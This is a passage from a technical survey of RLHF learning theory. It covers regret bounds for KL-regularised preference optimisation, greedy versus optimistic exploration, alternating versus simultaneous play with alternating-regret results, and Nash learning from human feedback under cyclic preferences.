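Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, use this observation to remove the exponential dependence. They argue that drawing the second response from the reference policy, as some earlier methods do, is a mistake because even a mediocre response will keep beating it. Their algorithm, SE-POPO, makes two changes to avoid the exponential factor, which Xie and colleagues had conjectured might be unavoidable.

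The optimistic bonus is now the probability, according to the reward model, that the best policy's response beats one from a fixed opponent, called the sampler. This probability replaces the best policy's value. Comparisons estimate such probabilities directly, so regret in win probability can be bounded without κ.

The algorithm also replaces the sampler at intervals with the policy it has just trained. This makes it possible to turn win probabilities back into rewards. Let y* be the best response, y the policy's response and y′ the sampler's. Chen and colleagues prove that if y is at most 1 better than y′, then

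r⋆(y*) − r⋆(y) ≤ 20 R_max · [P(y* beats y′) − P(y beats y′)],

where R_max is the width of the reward range. With rewards of 11 for y*, 10 for y and 9.5 for y′, the win probabilities are 82% and 62%, so a reward gap of 1 is about five times the difference in probability. If y′ instead had reward 0, the ratio would be about 35,000.

The inequality does not apply when the policy's reward exceeds the sampler's by more than 1. But such a policy is a much better sampler for the next interval, and rewards can rise by 1 only about R_max times, so the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy is polynomial in R_max. This guarantee covers only the final policy, not the total shortfall of the policies SE-POPO tries along the way.

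## When does regret grow more slowly than the square root of the number of rounds?

Regret grows as √T when each round's loss is proportional to the reward model's error. With d features and t comparisons, that error is typically about √(d/t), which adds up to about 2√(dT) over T rounds. A KL penalty reduces the loss from small errors by making it proportional to the squared error. The squared errors are about d/t, and they add up to only about d log T.

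### Why small errors cost so little

For any reward r, the KL-regularised objective equals β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π_r), as derived in the opening section. Under the true reward r⋆, it equals β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π⋆), where only the second term depends on the policy. A policy π_r that is optimal for a fitted reward r therefore falls short of the optimum by exactly β · KL(π_r ‖ π⋆).

When this divergence is expanded in the error e = r − r⋆, the first-order terms cancel. For each prompt this leaves

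J(r⋆, π⋆) − J(r⋆, π_r) = Var(e)/(2β),

where the variance is over responses from the optimal policy for some blend of r and r⋆. The first-order terms cancel because π⋆ is at the top of a smooth peak, where a small step in any direction loses almost no height.

Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equal probability, their true rewards are 1 and 0, and β = 1. If the reward model estimates the gap between them as 1.2, the policy picks the better response 76.9% of the time instead of the optimal 73.1%, which lowers the KL-regularised objective by 0.0037. An estimate of 1.1 halves the error and reduces the loss to 0.00095, about a quarter as much.

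With no penalty, the policy always picks the response with the higher score. An error in the scores then either changes nothing or reverses the order of two responses. If it reverses them, the loss is the full gap between their true rewards, which can be as large as the error.

### Logarithmic regret with a bonus

*Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gave the first logarithmic bound for a KL-regularised contextual bandit. In a contextual bandit, the learner receives a prompt, picks a response and sees a noisy score for that response only. The algorithm fits a reward model by least squares, adds a bonus for uncertain responses and plays the KL-optimal policy for the total. (Most papers on this subject write η for 1/β.)

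With F candidate reward models, the regret is of order (d_E/β) log(FT/δ), with probability at least 1 − δ. The eluder dimension d_E extends the elliptical potential argument beyond linear rewards. It measures how often reward models that agree on all earlier responses can still differ on a new one.

Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, obtained a logarithmic regret bound for Bradley-Terry comparisons, also using a bonus. They studied annotators who protect their privacy by reversing some answers at random; ordinary annotators are the limiting case with no reversals. The reversals slow learning, but regret still grows logarithmically. If annotators reverse 27% of their answers, each comparison is about a fifth as informative as one from an ordinary annotator.

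*Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves nearly matching upper and lower bounds for K responses to a single prompt. The estimated reward of a response that has appeared n times has a squared error of about 1/n, and summing this over all appearances of all responses gives about K log T. The upper bound is of order (K/β)(log T)², and no algorithm can guarantee less than order (K/β) log(β²T/K). Both bounds require β to be at least √(K/T). Under a weaker penalty, regret is of order √(KT), the same as with no penalty.

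### How long the logarithm takes to win

With all constants set to one, (d/β) log T is smaller than √(dT) only when T exceeds d(log T)²/β². The table uses d = 10 features. Its last column gives d/β², the round after which d/(βt) is a smaller bound on a single round's loss than √(d/t).

| β | Rounds until (d/β) log T is below √(dT) | Rounds until the squared-error limit is smaller |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | 10 |
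| 0.1 | 140,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 30 million | 100,000 |

At β = 0.01, the logarithmic bound after a million rounds is about 13,800, more than four times the √T bound of 3,200, even though it grows more slowly.

The middle column overstates the wait, because a learner can satisfy both limits at once. Its regret grows as √T for the first d/β² rounds and logarithmically afterwards. In simulations by Ji and colleagues with four responses and a million rounds, regret grew as √T when there was no penalty. With a penalty, growth gradually slowed, and a stronger penalty slowed it more.

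Even the result in the last column can require an impractical number of comparisons. A linear reward model with 4,096 features, scores between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1 reaches the faster rate after about 410,000 comparisons. That is more than twenty times as many as the online method of Asghari and colleagues needed to match offline training.

The faster rate also depends on holding β fixed and measuring regret with the penalty included. Suppose some policy earns more plain reward but has divergence D from the reference policy. The learner's plain-reward regret against it is at most about

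(d/β) log T + βDT.

The second term is the reward given up to stay near the reference. The best β is of order √(d log T/(DT)), which makes the total about 2√(dDT log T). A KL penalty therefore does not make regret grow more slowly than √T when regret is measured in plain reward.

### Greedy sampling

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, proved that regret can grow logarithmically without the bonus. In each round of their algorithm, an annotator compares one response from the current policy with one from the reference policy. The algorithm then fits the reward model to all the comparisons by maximum likelihood and switches to the KL-optimal policy for that model. Although the fitting is greedy, the policy remains random, and if rewards lie between 0 and 1, no response becomes more than e^(1/β) times rarer than under the reference policy.

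Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, give a shorter proof that also removes the eluder dimension. The proof is simplest when the learner observes scores, and the bound has the same order for Bradley-Terry comparisons.

1. The shortfall in round t is at most Sₜ/β, where Sₜ is the mean squared error of the fitted reward under a blend of the kind described above.
2. Fitting guarantees that the reward model is accurate on its own data. Its mean squared errors under the t − 1 earlier policies add up to at most 72 log(2FT³/δ).
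3. Any two KL-optimal policies for rewards between 0 and 1 give a response probabilities within a factor of e^(2/β) of each other. Sₜ is therefore at most e^(2/β) times the average error under the earlier policies, or 72 e^(2/β) log(2FT³/δ)/(t − 1).

Summing 1/(t − 1) over the rounds gives about log T, so regret is of order (e^(2/β)/β) · log T · log(FT/δ).

The last step would also work if every response had come from the reference policy, and the factor would be smaller, e^(1/β). The proof therefore doesn't show any benefit from collecting comparisons with an improving policy. It works because the penalty keeps all the policies similar enough that data from any one of them is useful for learning about the others.

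Both papers extend their results to general preferences, where the probability that one response beats another need not come from rewards. The policy is then the equilibrium of a KL-regularised game against a copy of itself, and its shortfall is measured against the strongest opponent. The original bound for this case contained a factor of e^(9/β)/β³, which Wang and colleagues reduced to e^(1/β)/β. At β = 1, this makes the bound about 3,000 times smaller for the same algorithm, which means that much of the original constant came from looseness in the proof.

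### Cyclic preferences and other penalties

These proofs rely on the exact formula for the KL-optimal policy. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, asked whether other penalties also give fast rates. In their model, each response has a vector φ(y) of d features, and

P(y beats y′) = σ(φ(y)ᵀ Θ φ(y′)),

where Θ is an unknown matrix with Θᵀ = −Θ. This condition, called skew-symmetry, ensures that the two responses' chances of winning add up to one.

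The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which φ(y) = (r(y), 1) and Θ has entries 1 and −1 off the diagonal, because the product is then r(y) − r(y′). Other features allow cycles. If three responses are placed at equal angles around a unit circle and the off-diagonal entries are 2 and −2, each response beats the next one around the circle 85% of the time, which no set of rewards can reproduce.

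The penalty can be any strongly convex function of the policy, meaning one that curves upwards at least as much as some quadratic. Let X be the policy's shortfall against its strongest opponent and ε the error in the estimate of Θ. Skew-symmetry makes the first-order effect of the error zero when the opponent is identical to the policy, so this effect is at most about ε times the distance between the two policies. Strong convexity limits this distance to about √(X/β), since an opponent far from the policy would incur a large penalty. Up to constants, X ≤ ε√(X/β) + ε², and solving for X gives a bound of order ε²/β + ε².

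Greedy sampling then satisfies two regret bounds at once, of order

(d⁴/(β C_min)) (log T)² and (d²/√C_min) √T log T.

The √T bound does not contain β, so it still holds without the penalty. Neither bound has a factor exponential in 1/β. Instead, Lee and colleagues assume that a known exploration policy, which supplies the second response in every comparison, covers all feature directions. C_min is the average squared feature value in the least-covered direction. Since feature vectors have length at most 1, C_min is at most 1/d.

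Because of its powers of d, the polylogarithmic bound becomes smaller than the square-root bound only after many rounds. With d = 10, C_min = 1/10, β = 1 and the other constants set to one, this takes about 21 million rounds.

### Constant regret for the top-ranked response

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, proved that another kind of regret, temperature-zero regret, stops growing altogether. In each round, it measures how far the true reward of the response that the fitted reward model ranks highest falls below that of the best response. The responses that the policy generates are not counted.

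Suppose a reward model has exactly learned the rewards of two responses, 1 and 0, with β = 1 and a reference policy that gives each response equal probability. Temperature-zero regret and KL-regularised regret both stop growing. But the policy still picks the worse response 27% of the time, so regret in plain reward grows by 0.27 every round.

The theorem needs four conditions:

- The true reward is among the candidate reward models, and annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model.
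- The class of reward models is compact, so a finite number of them can approximate all the others to any chosen accuracy.
- Every reward model in the class has a unique best response for almost every prompt, and it leads all other responses by at least a fixed margin Δ.
- The algorithm finds the exact best fit and the exact KL-optimal policy in every round.

Under these conditions, any reward model whose top-ranked responses incur regret fits the comparisons worse on average than the true reward model, by at least some minimum amount. The probability that such a model fits best after t comparisons eventually falls at least as fast as e^(−ct) for some c > 0. These probabilities have a finite sum over t, so expected regret stays below a constant.

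This is consistent with the √T lower bounds. In the proofs of those bounds, the horizon T is fixed first, and the problem is then built so that the best response leads by only about √(K/T). T rounds are too few to identify it reliably, and losing √(K/T) in each round adds up to √(KT). Kang's condition fixes Δ in advance, which excludes these problems once T is large. Temperature-zero regret also doesn't count the inferior responses that the policy produces while collecting comparisons, which is why constant regret is compatible with the logarithmic lower bound for KL-regularised regret too.

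The margin condition is much more restrictive than Kang's description of the conditions as minor and realistic suggests. A reward model with continuously adjustable weights can satisfy it only if all settings of the weights agree on the best responses. If two settings disagree, moving the weights gradually from one to the other must produce a tie at some point. Near-identical paraphrases cause a similar problem, because whenever they are the best responses, one would have to be better than the other by at least Δ.

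The constant can also be very large. If rewards lie between −B and B, c shrinks in proportion to e^(−8B/β). With B = 1, β = 1 and a minimum difference in fit of 0.1 on pairs from the reference policy, 1/c is about 280 million rounds. In Kang's simulation, with six possible responses, a true margin of 0.27 and β between 1/3 and 1, regret levelled off after about 100 rounds. The fast learning seems real in this small example, but the theorem does not explain it, because the simulated class includes a reward model that scores all responses equally and so violates the margin condition.

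### When explicit exploration is worth its cost

The exponential factor in the greedy bounds can reflect a real delay. Let β = 0.1, and let the reference policy produce response B once in 22,000 attempts and response A otherwise. B's true reward is 1 and A's is 0, so the optimal policy picks B half the time. Suppose greedy fitting gives B the same score as A until a comparison includes B. The policy stays at the reference until annotators first see B, after about 11,000 rounds and a total regret of about 760. An optimistic reward model gives B a score of 1 from the start, so annotators see it within about two rounds. If β = 0.05 and the reference policy produces B with probability e^(−20), the wait under greedy fitting is about 240 million rounds.

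For scores between 0 and 1, Wang and colleagues' bound for greedy sampling is better than the bonus method's when e^(2/β) log T is smaller than the eluder dimension. For linear rewards with d features, the eluder dimension is of order d log T, so the condition is roughly e^(2/β) < d. With 4,096 features, β must be above 0.24. Lowering β to weaken the penalty and pursue plain reward therefore soon violates the condition. With β of about 4/log T, the greedy bound implies that the average gap in plain reward shrinks only in proportion to 1/log T, compared with roughly 1/√T for the bonus method.

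Experiments partly support this. Wang and colleagues tested three prompts, three responses and five candidate reward models over 5,000 rounds, with the penalty strength β ranging from 2 down to 0.0005. Greedy sampling had much lower regret than the bonus method when the penalty was strong or moderate, but higher regret when it was weak. In simulations by Wu and colleagues, with six responses and β = 1, greedy sampling had slightly higher regret than methods with a bonus. Those bonuses were small, which may explain why the two studies' results differ, because a large bonus wastes rounds on responses that are merely unfamiliar.

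Greedy sampling is also much easier to run, because it needs no confidence set. A developer with a strong penalty and a reference policy that already produces good responses has little reason to add a bonus.

Both approaches keep regret logarithmic only if the rewards are realisable. Suppose the best available reward model has errors with a standard deviation of 0.05 that more data cannot remove. At β = 0.1, regret then grows by about 0.0125 per round, reaching 1,250 after 100,000 rounds. This exceeds the logarithmic bound, which is 1,150 for d = 10.

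Inexact policy optimisation has a similar effect. A policy that misses the optimum by 0.001 in every round adds 1,000 to the regret over a million rounds. Its probability ratios can also become unbounded, and greedy sampling depends on bounded ones. In the opening section's example, with β = 0.1 and an even reference policy, the exact policy for the mistaken reward model still occasionally produced B, the better response. A policy that never produces B scores only 0.000005 lower on the objective, a difference too small for practical training to detect. If both responses in each comparison come from that policy, as in Kang's algorithm, B never appears and the mistake becomes permanent. Wu and colleagues avoid this by drawing one response from the reference policy, which produces B half the time.

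## Does it matter whether the players move in turn or at the same time?

The earlier proof for the averaged policy pairs each policy with the reward model from the same round, as if both players moved at once. In preference training they usually take turns. With plain gradient steps, taking turns can stop the players from diverging. But this benefit depends on the update rule, and simultaneous players who predict each other's moves can converge at the same rate.

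### A game where the order decides the outcome

Suppose one player chooses a number x to minimise the product xy, and the other chooses y to maximise it. The equilibrium is x = y = 0. With step size η, simultaneous gradient steps are

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − η yₜ and yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + η xₜ.

Squaring the two updates and adding them gives xₜ₊₁² + yₜ₊₁² = (1 + η²)(xₜ² + yₜ²), so the players move away from equilibrium in every round. With η = 0.1, their distance from it grows about 145-fold in 1,000 rounds.

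If the players take turns, the second player responds to the new x, so yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + η xₜ₊₁. The quantity x² + y² − ηxy then stays constant. For η below 2, this confines the players to an ellipse, so they circle the equilibrium without diverging. At η = 0.1, their distance from the equilibrium varies by about 5%.

In *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019) prove a conservation law of this kind for games in which x and y are vectors. They also explain geometrically that with infinitely small steps the players would follow a circle, but a simultaneous step of finite length follows the tangent and always ends outside the circle.

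When the players move simultaneously with step size η = 0.1, averaging their play does not bring it close to equilibrium. Starting from x = 1 and y = 0, the average over 1,000 rounds is 1.44 from equilibrium, farther away than the starting point. When the players alternate, the average is within about 0.02 of equilibrium.

Simultaneous players can limit the growth in their distance from equilibrium by using a smaller step. If η = 1/√T, that distance grows by a factor of at most √e, or about 1.65, over the whole run. Their average then lies within about 2.65/√T of equilibrium, or 0.084 after 1,000 rounds. Alternating players can keep η fixed, and their average approaches equilibrium at a rate of 1/T.

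Probabilities are bounded, unlike x and y here. *Why Alternation Speeds Up Counterfactual Regret Minimization?* (Li and Huang, 2026) reports that Nan and colleagues have proved the 1/T rate for alternating gradient steps in games where the players' choices are bounded, as long as the payoff is linear in each player's choice.

### Alternating regret

Ordinary regret does not fit players who take turns. Suppose the reward player chooses rₜ and the policy player then responds with πₜ. The reward player's regret bound covers the payoffs V(πₜ, rₜ). But the policy player's algorithm had chosen πₜ₋₁ when rₜ arrived, so its regret bound covers V(πₜ₋₁, rₜ). Adding the two regrets no longer cancels the payoffs. The duality gap of the averaged play is at most

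(R_π + R_r)/T − (1/T) Σₜ [V(πₜ, rₜ) − V(πₜ₋₁, rₜ)].

The bracket measures how much the policy's latest update raised its payoff under the reward model it had just seen. With Hedge and linear payoffs, this is never negative, so taking turns cannot weaken Hedge's guarantee. Other algorithms can make it negative, and *Solving optimization problems with Blackwell approachability* (2022) notes that the usual theorem can then fail.

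Alternating regret removes the mismatch by counting every loss twice:

alternating regret = Σₜ [fₜ(zₜ) + fₜ(zₜ₊₁)] − 2 min_z Σₜ fₜ(z).

The learner chooses zₜ before seeing the loss fₜ and zₜ₊₁ after seeing it. In *Alternating Regret for Online Convex Optimization*, Hait, Li and colleagues (2025) call the part of alternating regret that involves zₜ₊₁ "cheating regret". It is often negative, so it can offset a large ordinary regret.

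The offset can be complete. In the earlier example, where a payoff of 1 alternates between choices A and B, Hedge with too large a step had an ordinary regret of 293, but its alternating regret is exactly zero. Hedge loses by favouring A before B's payoff, but it gains the same amount by favouring A after A's payoff, when that payoff counts for the second time.

Hait and colleagues prove that alternating regret controls the duality gap. Let A_r and A_π be the two players' alternating regrets, and suppose that V lies between −1 and 1. The reward player's total contains V(πₜ, rₜ) and V(πₜ, rₜ₊₁) for every round. The policy player's total contains V(πₜ₋₁, rₜ) and V(πₜ, rₜ) with the opposite sign. Adding them cancels everything except one payoff at the start and one at the end, which together contribute at most 2. Since V is concave in the policy and convex in the reward model, the averaged play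 satisfies

duality gap ≤ (A_π + A_r + 2)/(2T).

In the xy game, alternating regret has an exact formula. The x player's step gives yₜ = (xₜ − xₜ₊₁)/η, so its double charge (xₜ + xₜ₊₁)yₜ equals (xₜ² − xₜ₊₁²)/η, and the sum over rounds telescopes. Against any fixed number u, its alternating regret after T steps from x₀ is

[(x₀ − u)² − (x_T − u)²]/η.

This is at most (x₀ − u)²/η, whatever the y player does. The bound does not grow with T, and a larger step size makes it smaller. The formula fails once the learner has to project its steps back into a bounded set.

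### From √T to a constant

Ordinary regret grows as √T against arbitrary losses, even with only two choices. *Alternation makes the adversary weaker in two-player games* (Cevher, Cutkosky and colleagues, 2023) shows that alternating regret can grow more slowly against any opponent. For linear losses, the bound is of order T^(1/3), ignoring logarithms, when the learner picks probabilities over a list of choices, and of order log T when there are only two choices or the learner picks a point in a ball.

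Hait and colleagues found that plain Hedge already achieves T^(1/3). Its alternating regret over d choices, with losses between −1 and 1, is at most

2(log d)/η + (4/3)η²T.

In the bound on ordinary regret, the second term is proportional to ηT. Alternating regret counts each loss twice, and most of the effect of reacting to the loss cancels between the two counts, leaving a term proportional to η²T. The best step is therefore of order T^(−1/3), larger than the usual T^(−1/2). Plain Hedge with a fixed step cannot achieve a better rate. Its alternating regret is at least of order η²T if three choices take turns having a loss of 1, and at least of order 1/η if the same choice has a loss of 1 in every round.

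Hait and colleagues also extended the T^(1/3) rate to convex losses. Replacing a convex loss by its tangent at zₜ works for ordinary regret but not for alternating regret, which also evaluates the loss at zₜ₊₁, where its slope may differ. They therefore used continuous Hedge, which gives every point of a d-dimensional set a weight that falls exponentially with its total past loss, and plays the weighted average. Its alternating regret is of order d^(2/3)T^(1/3), up to logarithmic factors.

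Two papers settled the best possible rates in August 2026. *Optimal Alternating Regret for Online Learning and Games* (Tao and Zheng, 2026) and *Minimax Alternating Regret for the Experts Problem and Online Convex Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) independently proved that alternating regret over d choices need not grow with T. Tao and Zheng's bound is 8 log d and Zhang's is 10 log d. For convex losses on a d-dimensional set, both papers obtained a bound of order d log(1 + T/d).

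The table gives the guaranteed duality gap when each player has two choices and payoffs lie between −1 and 1. Each version of Hedge uses the step size that minimises its bound.

| Rounds T | Simultaneous Hedge | Alternating Hedge | Tao and Zheng's algorithm, alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.065 |
| 10,000 | 0.024 | 0.0057 | 0.00065 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0024 | 0.00026 | 0.0000065 |

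Both papers prove matching lower bounds. In Zhang's construction for a list of d choices, an opponent repeatedly keeps a random half of the remaining choices, giving them a loss of −1 and all others a loss of 1. The learner cannot predict which half the opponent will keep, so its expected loss is at least 1 higher per round than that of the last remaining choice. The opponent can repeat this about log₂ d times before only one choice is left.

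For convex losses, some dependence on T is unavoidable even on a two-dimensional disk. The opponent moves the best point around the edge in ever smaller steps. Each step adds a roughly constant amount to the learner's loss but takes many more rounds than the last, so only about log T steps fit into the run.

### How the constant bound works

Tao and Zheng's algorithm is alternation-aware Hedge. It exploits the fact that the learner already knows half of what it will pay: the choice in round t incurs the previous loss cₜ₋₁ again, plus the unknown loss cₜ. Let Lₜ₋₁(i) be choice i's total so far, with each loss counted twice except the latest, which counts once. The algorithm computes

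pₜ(i) ∝ exp(−Lₜ₋₁(i)/8 − (cₜ₋₁(i) − θ)²/32),

where θ is the average of cₜ₋₁ under pₜ itself. It then plays choice i with probability

pₜ(i) · (1 − (cₜ₋₁(i) − θ)/2).

The last factor favours choices that did better than average in the previous round. Suppose two choices have equal totals and their latest losses were 1 and −1. Ordinary Hedge would play each half the time, while alternation-aware Hedge would play the first 25% of the time and the second 75%.

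The proof resembles the earlier one for Hedge, but instead of the total weight W, Tao and Zheng follow a corrected quantity,

Φₜ = log Σᵢ exp(Rₜ₋₁(i)/8 − (cₜ₋₁(i) − θₜ)²/32),

where Rₜ₋₁(i) is the alternating regret so far against choice i. This quantity starts at log d, and they show that no loss can make it rise. The worst loss for the learner is an exact reversal of the previous one, which leaves Φ unchanged. After T rounds Φ is still at least an eighth of the alternating regret against every choice, so that regret is at most 8 log d.

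Zhang's algorithm corrects Hedge in a similar way, but with explicit formulas that avoid solving for θ.

A constant bound on alternating regret does not contradict the √T lower bound on ordinary regret. In the earlier coin-flip example, alternation-aware Hedge still has ordinary regret of order √T, but its negative regret on the losses it has already seen offsets this.

### Simultaneous players who predict

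Simultaneous players can also reach the 1/T rate by predicting the next loss. The usual name for such updates is optimistic, but they have nothing to do with the optimistic fitting of reward models. Optimistic Hedge multiplies each choice's probability by

exp(−η(2ℓₜ − ℓₜ₋₁)),

where ℓₜ is the choice's latest loss. The update counts the latest loss a second time as a forecast of the next one, and removes the forecast made a round earlier.

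In the xy game, the same idea changes the first player's step to xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − η(2yₜ − yₜ₋₁), with a matching change for y. At η = 0.1, the distance from equilibrium falls to about 0.6% of its starting value after 1,000 rounds. The last iterate itself approaches equilibrium, whereas alternating gradient steps keep circling it at almost the same distance.

Ha (2026), in *A Horizon-Independent Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*, uses a regret bound that shows where the gain comes from. For a small enough step,

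regret ≤ (log d)/η + (2η/3) Σₜ Var(ℓₜ − ℓₜ₋₁) − (η/3) Σₜ Var(ℓₜ₋₁),

with the variances taken over the learner's current choice probabilities. The first sum is the error of the forecasts. When both players take small steps, consecutive losses are similar, so the forecast errors are small and the last term can offset them.

In two-player zero-sum games, optimistic methods have long achieved total regret that does not grow with T, and therefore a duality gap of order 1/T. Ha proves that each player's own regret under Optimistic Hedge also stays bounded, even in games that have more than two players or are not zero-sum. The proof shows that a suitable constant step exists for each size of game but does not give its value, so developers could not use the theorem to choose one.

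Both routes therefore reach 1/T, and the best achievable rate does not depend on whether players take turns. Tao and Zheng bound a learner's alternating regret against any opponent, whereas the constant regret of Optimistic Hedge depends on every player using it, because an opponent who keeps reversing the losses makes every forecast wrong.

### When taking turns is not enough

Taking turns did not help in the earlier game with two responses and two reward models. Each player switched to a full best response to the other's latest move, and these changes were too large for averaging to find the equilibrium.

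Fictitious play is less extreme, because each player best-responds to the opponent's average past play. Li and Huang and Zhang both cite a result by Lazarsfeld and colleagues for matching pennies, a game in which two players each show heads or tails and one wins if the coins match. When the players take turns, fictitious play has regret of at least order √T from almost every starting point. An optimistic version with simultaneous moves has constant regret in this game.

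Predictive regret matching+ is another exception. Regret matching+ keeps a running total for each choice of how much better that choice would have done than the learner, resets negative totals to zero, and plays choices in proportion to their totals. The predictive version adds a forecast of the next loss. Hait and colleagues give one choice losses that alternate between 1 and −1/2, and the other a constant loss of 0. The algorithm shifts towards the better second choice so slowly that its alternating regret is of order √T, worse than that of plain Hedge. This result is for a fixed sequence of losses, and the algorithm often converges quickly in self-play, where the losses come from another learner.

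Poker programs rely on regret matching+ with alternating moves, which Li and Huang say routinely make it ten to a hundred times faster than simultaneous moves do. A common explanation is that seeing the opponent's new move works like a perfect forecast. Li and Huang tested this explanation on a family of games with two choices per player. They let two versions of regret matching+ see the opponent's new move. The first stored the resulting information in its running totals, as alternation does, while the second used it as a forecast for one round and then discarded it. The second version's final duality gap was between 5 and 154 times larger than the first's, with a median of about 29.

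Fictitious play does better with prediction and regret matching+ does better with alternation, so neither mechanism can replace the other. Li and Huang ran wider tests on 47 matrix games and three small card and dice games. In these tests, whether alternation did better than two-sided prediction also depended on the kind of game, but alternation still did better than plain simultaneous moves.

### Applying the bounds to preference training

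With a fixed set of N comparisons, a faster convergence rate in the number of rounds T would save rounds but would not reduce the statistical error, which is of order 1/√N. If all constants are one, a method whose optimisation error shrinks as 1/√T needs about N rounds to reach that level, while a 1/T method needs about √N. For the 60,000 comparisons in UltraFeedback, that is about 245 rounds instead of 60,000.

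To get this benefit, a developer would need full feedback, meaning the loss of every available choice in every round. A reward model can score any response, but nobody can score all of them, so developers estimate the losses from samples. Sampling noise does little harm to ordinary regret, because the learner chose zₜ before the noise in fₜ appeared. Alternating regret also applies fₜ to zₜ₊₁, which already depends on that noise. Suppose two responses are equally good and their estimated losses have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. Alternation-aware Hedge shifts towards the response with the lower estimated loss, so the estimated loss of its next choice is too low by about 0.01 on average, an error that does not shrink with more rounds.

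The constant bound also requires a payoff that is linear in the policy's probabilities, which rules out a KL penalty. For convex losses, the bound grows with the dimension of the set, here roughly the number of possible responses, which makes it useless for text. Dropping the penalty and starting from the reference policy avoids this problem. Tao and Zheng's analysis then limits the alternating regret against any policy π to 8 · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + 1/4. Half of this regret per round enters the duality gap. If π returns the best of 100 reference responses and rewards lie between 0 and 1, that half falls below 0.05 after 186 rounds, compared with about 920 under Hedge's ordinary bound.

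The reward player cannot use that shortcut, because the negative log-likelihood is convex but not linear. With 4,096 adjustable weights and losses scaled to lie between −1 and 1, Tao and Zheng's bound after 10,000 rounds is about 39,300, while no learner's alternating regret can exceed 40,000. Online gradient descent has an ordinary regret of at most DM√T, which does not depend on the number of weights. If DM = 2, its guarantee is better than Tao and Zheng's for roughly the first 16 billion rounds. The continuous algorithm also has to average over a 4,096-dimensional set in every round, which would take a great deal of computation.

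Both players must also run algorithms with small alternating regret. A regret bound for the policy holds whatever the reward player does, but it doesn't limit the reward player's part of the duality gap.

The preference-optimisation methods covered so far do not use these bounds. The players in SPAC and APPO take turns, but the proofs combine an ordinary √T regret bound for the policy with a reward player that almost fully minimises its loss in each round. Such a player can have large alternating regret, because the next policy may exploit its latest choice. It would have to move more gradually to reach a 1/T rate through alternating regret. Ha mentions language-model alignment only as one application of learning in games. The constant bounds are only about two months old, so preference-optimisation researchers have had little time to adopt them.

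## How does a game between two policies compare with a game between policy and reward model?

A reward model gives each response a single score, so it can only represent preferences that form a ranking. Nash learning from human feedback does not require preferences to form a ranking. Two policies answer the same prompt, an annotator picks the better response, and each policy is trained to give the preferred response. The goal is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

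*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* proposed this game in 2023. It replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the probability that a person would prefer the first.

### A cycle that no reward model can represent

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and 40% of annotators rank them A > B > C, 35% rank them B > C > A, and 25% rank them C > A > B. Each annotator is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle in which A beats B 65% of the time, B beats C 75% of the time and C beats A 60% of the time. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) uses a population with this kind of cycle, known as the Condorcet paradox, to compare methods of preference optimisation.

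No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, because A would need a higher score than B, B than C, and C than A. If the data contain equal numbers of all three pairs, the Bradley-Terry fit puts B first, since B wins 55% of its comparisons, A 52.5% and C 42.5%. With no KL penalty, the policy then always picks B, although 65% of annotators prefer A to B. The fit's first choice also depends on which pairs are compared. It is A if the data omit comparisons of A with C, B if they omit A with B, and C if they omit B with C.

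The equilibrium policy of the preference game picks A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. Each response wins half its comparisons against this mixture, so no policy can beat it.

The equilibrium also changes smoothly with the population, as *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* shows with a similar example. Suppose the three groups make up 34%, 33% and 33% of annotators. A reward model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair ranks A first, so the policy always picks A. If one annotator in a hundred moves from the first group to the second, that policy always picks B instead, while the equilibrium probabilities change by only two percentage points. However, the equilibrium policy answers at random, which Pásztor and colleagues consider undesirable where consistency matters.

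The two objectives can disagree even when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Suppose one policy always earns a reward of 1, while another earns 10 in a fifth of its responses and 0 in the rest. The second has twice the average reward but loses 58% of its comparisons with the first, because a response that earns 10 raises the average a lot but counts as only one win.

### What refitting the reward model already achieves

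Reward models cope better with cycles when developers refit them to fresh comparisons in every round. Suppose the reward model has a separate score for each response, and the data are unlimited comparisons between pairs drawn from the current policy πₜ. At the best fit, the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to every score is zero, which gives

Σ_y′ πₜ(y′) · σ(r(y) − r(y′)) = P(y beats πₜ).

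The reward model therefore reproduces each response's overall win rate against the current policy, even if it is wrong about individual pairs. When all preferences are close to even, the sigmoid is almost linear and r(y) is about 4 · P(y beats πₜ) plus a constant. A small mirror descent step on these rewards is then nearly the same as a step in the preference game with η four times as large. Preference cycles do more harm when the reward model is fitted once, or mostly to old comparisons, because its scores then reflect win rates against an earlier policy.

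### One policy against itself

The preference game is symmetric, so two players that start from the same policy and use the same algorithm make identical moves. One policy can therefore play both sides. Both copies learn from the same round's win rates, so this is simultaneous play with a single learner.

The proof is shorter than for a policy and a reward model. Without a KL penalty, the learner's payoff in each round is its win rate against itself, which is always one half. The average of P(π beats πₜ) over the rounds is P(π beats π̄), because a win rate is linear in the opponent's probabilities. The learner's external regret R_π therefore satisfies

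R_π/T = max_π P(π beats π̄) − 1/2.

The regret per round equals the strongest opponent's win rate against the averaged policy minus 50%. By symmetry, the duality gap is twice this amount. If Hedge starts from the reference policy and runs for the 920 rounds given by the earlier bound, no policy with a divergence of at most 4.6, such as one that returns the best of 100 reference responses, can beat the averaged policy more than 55% of the time.

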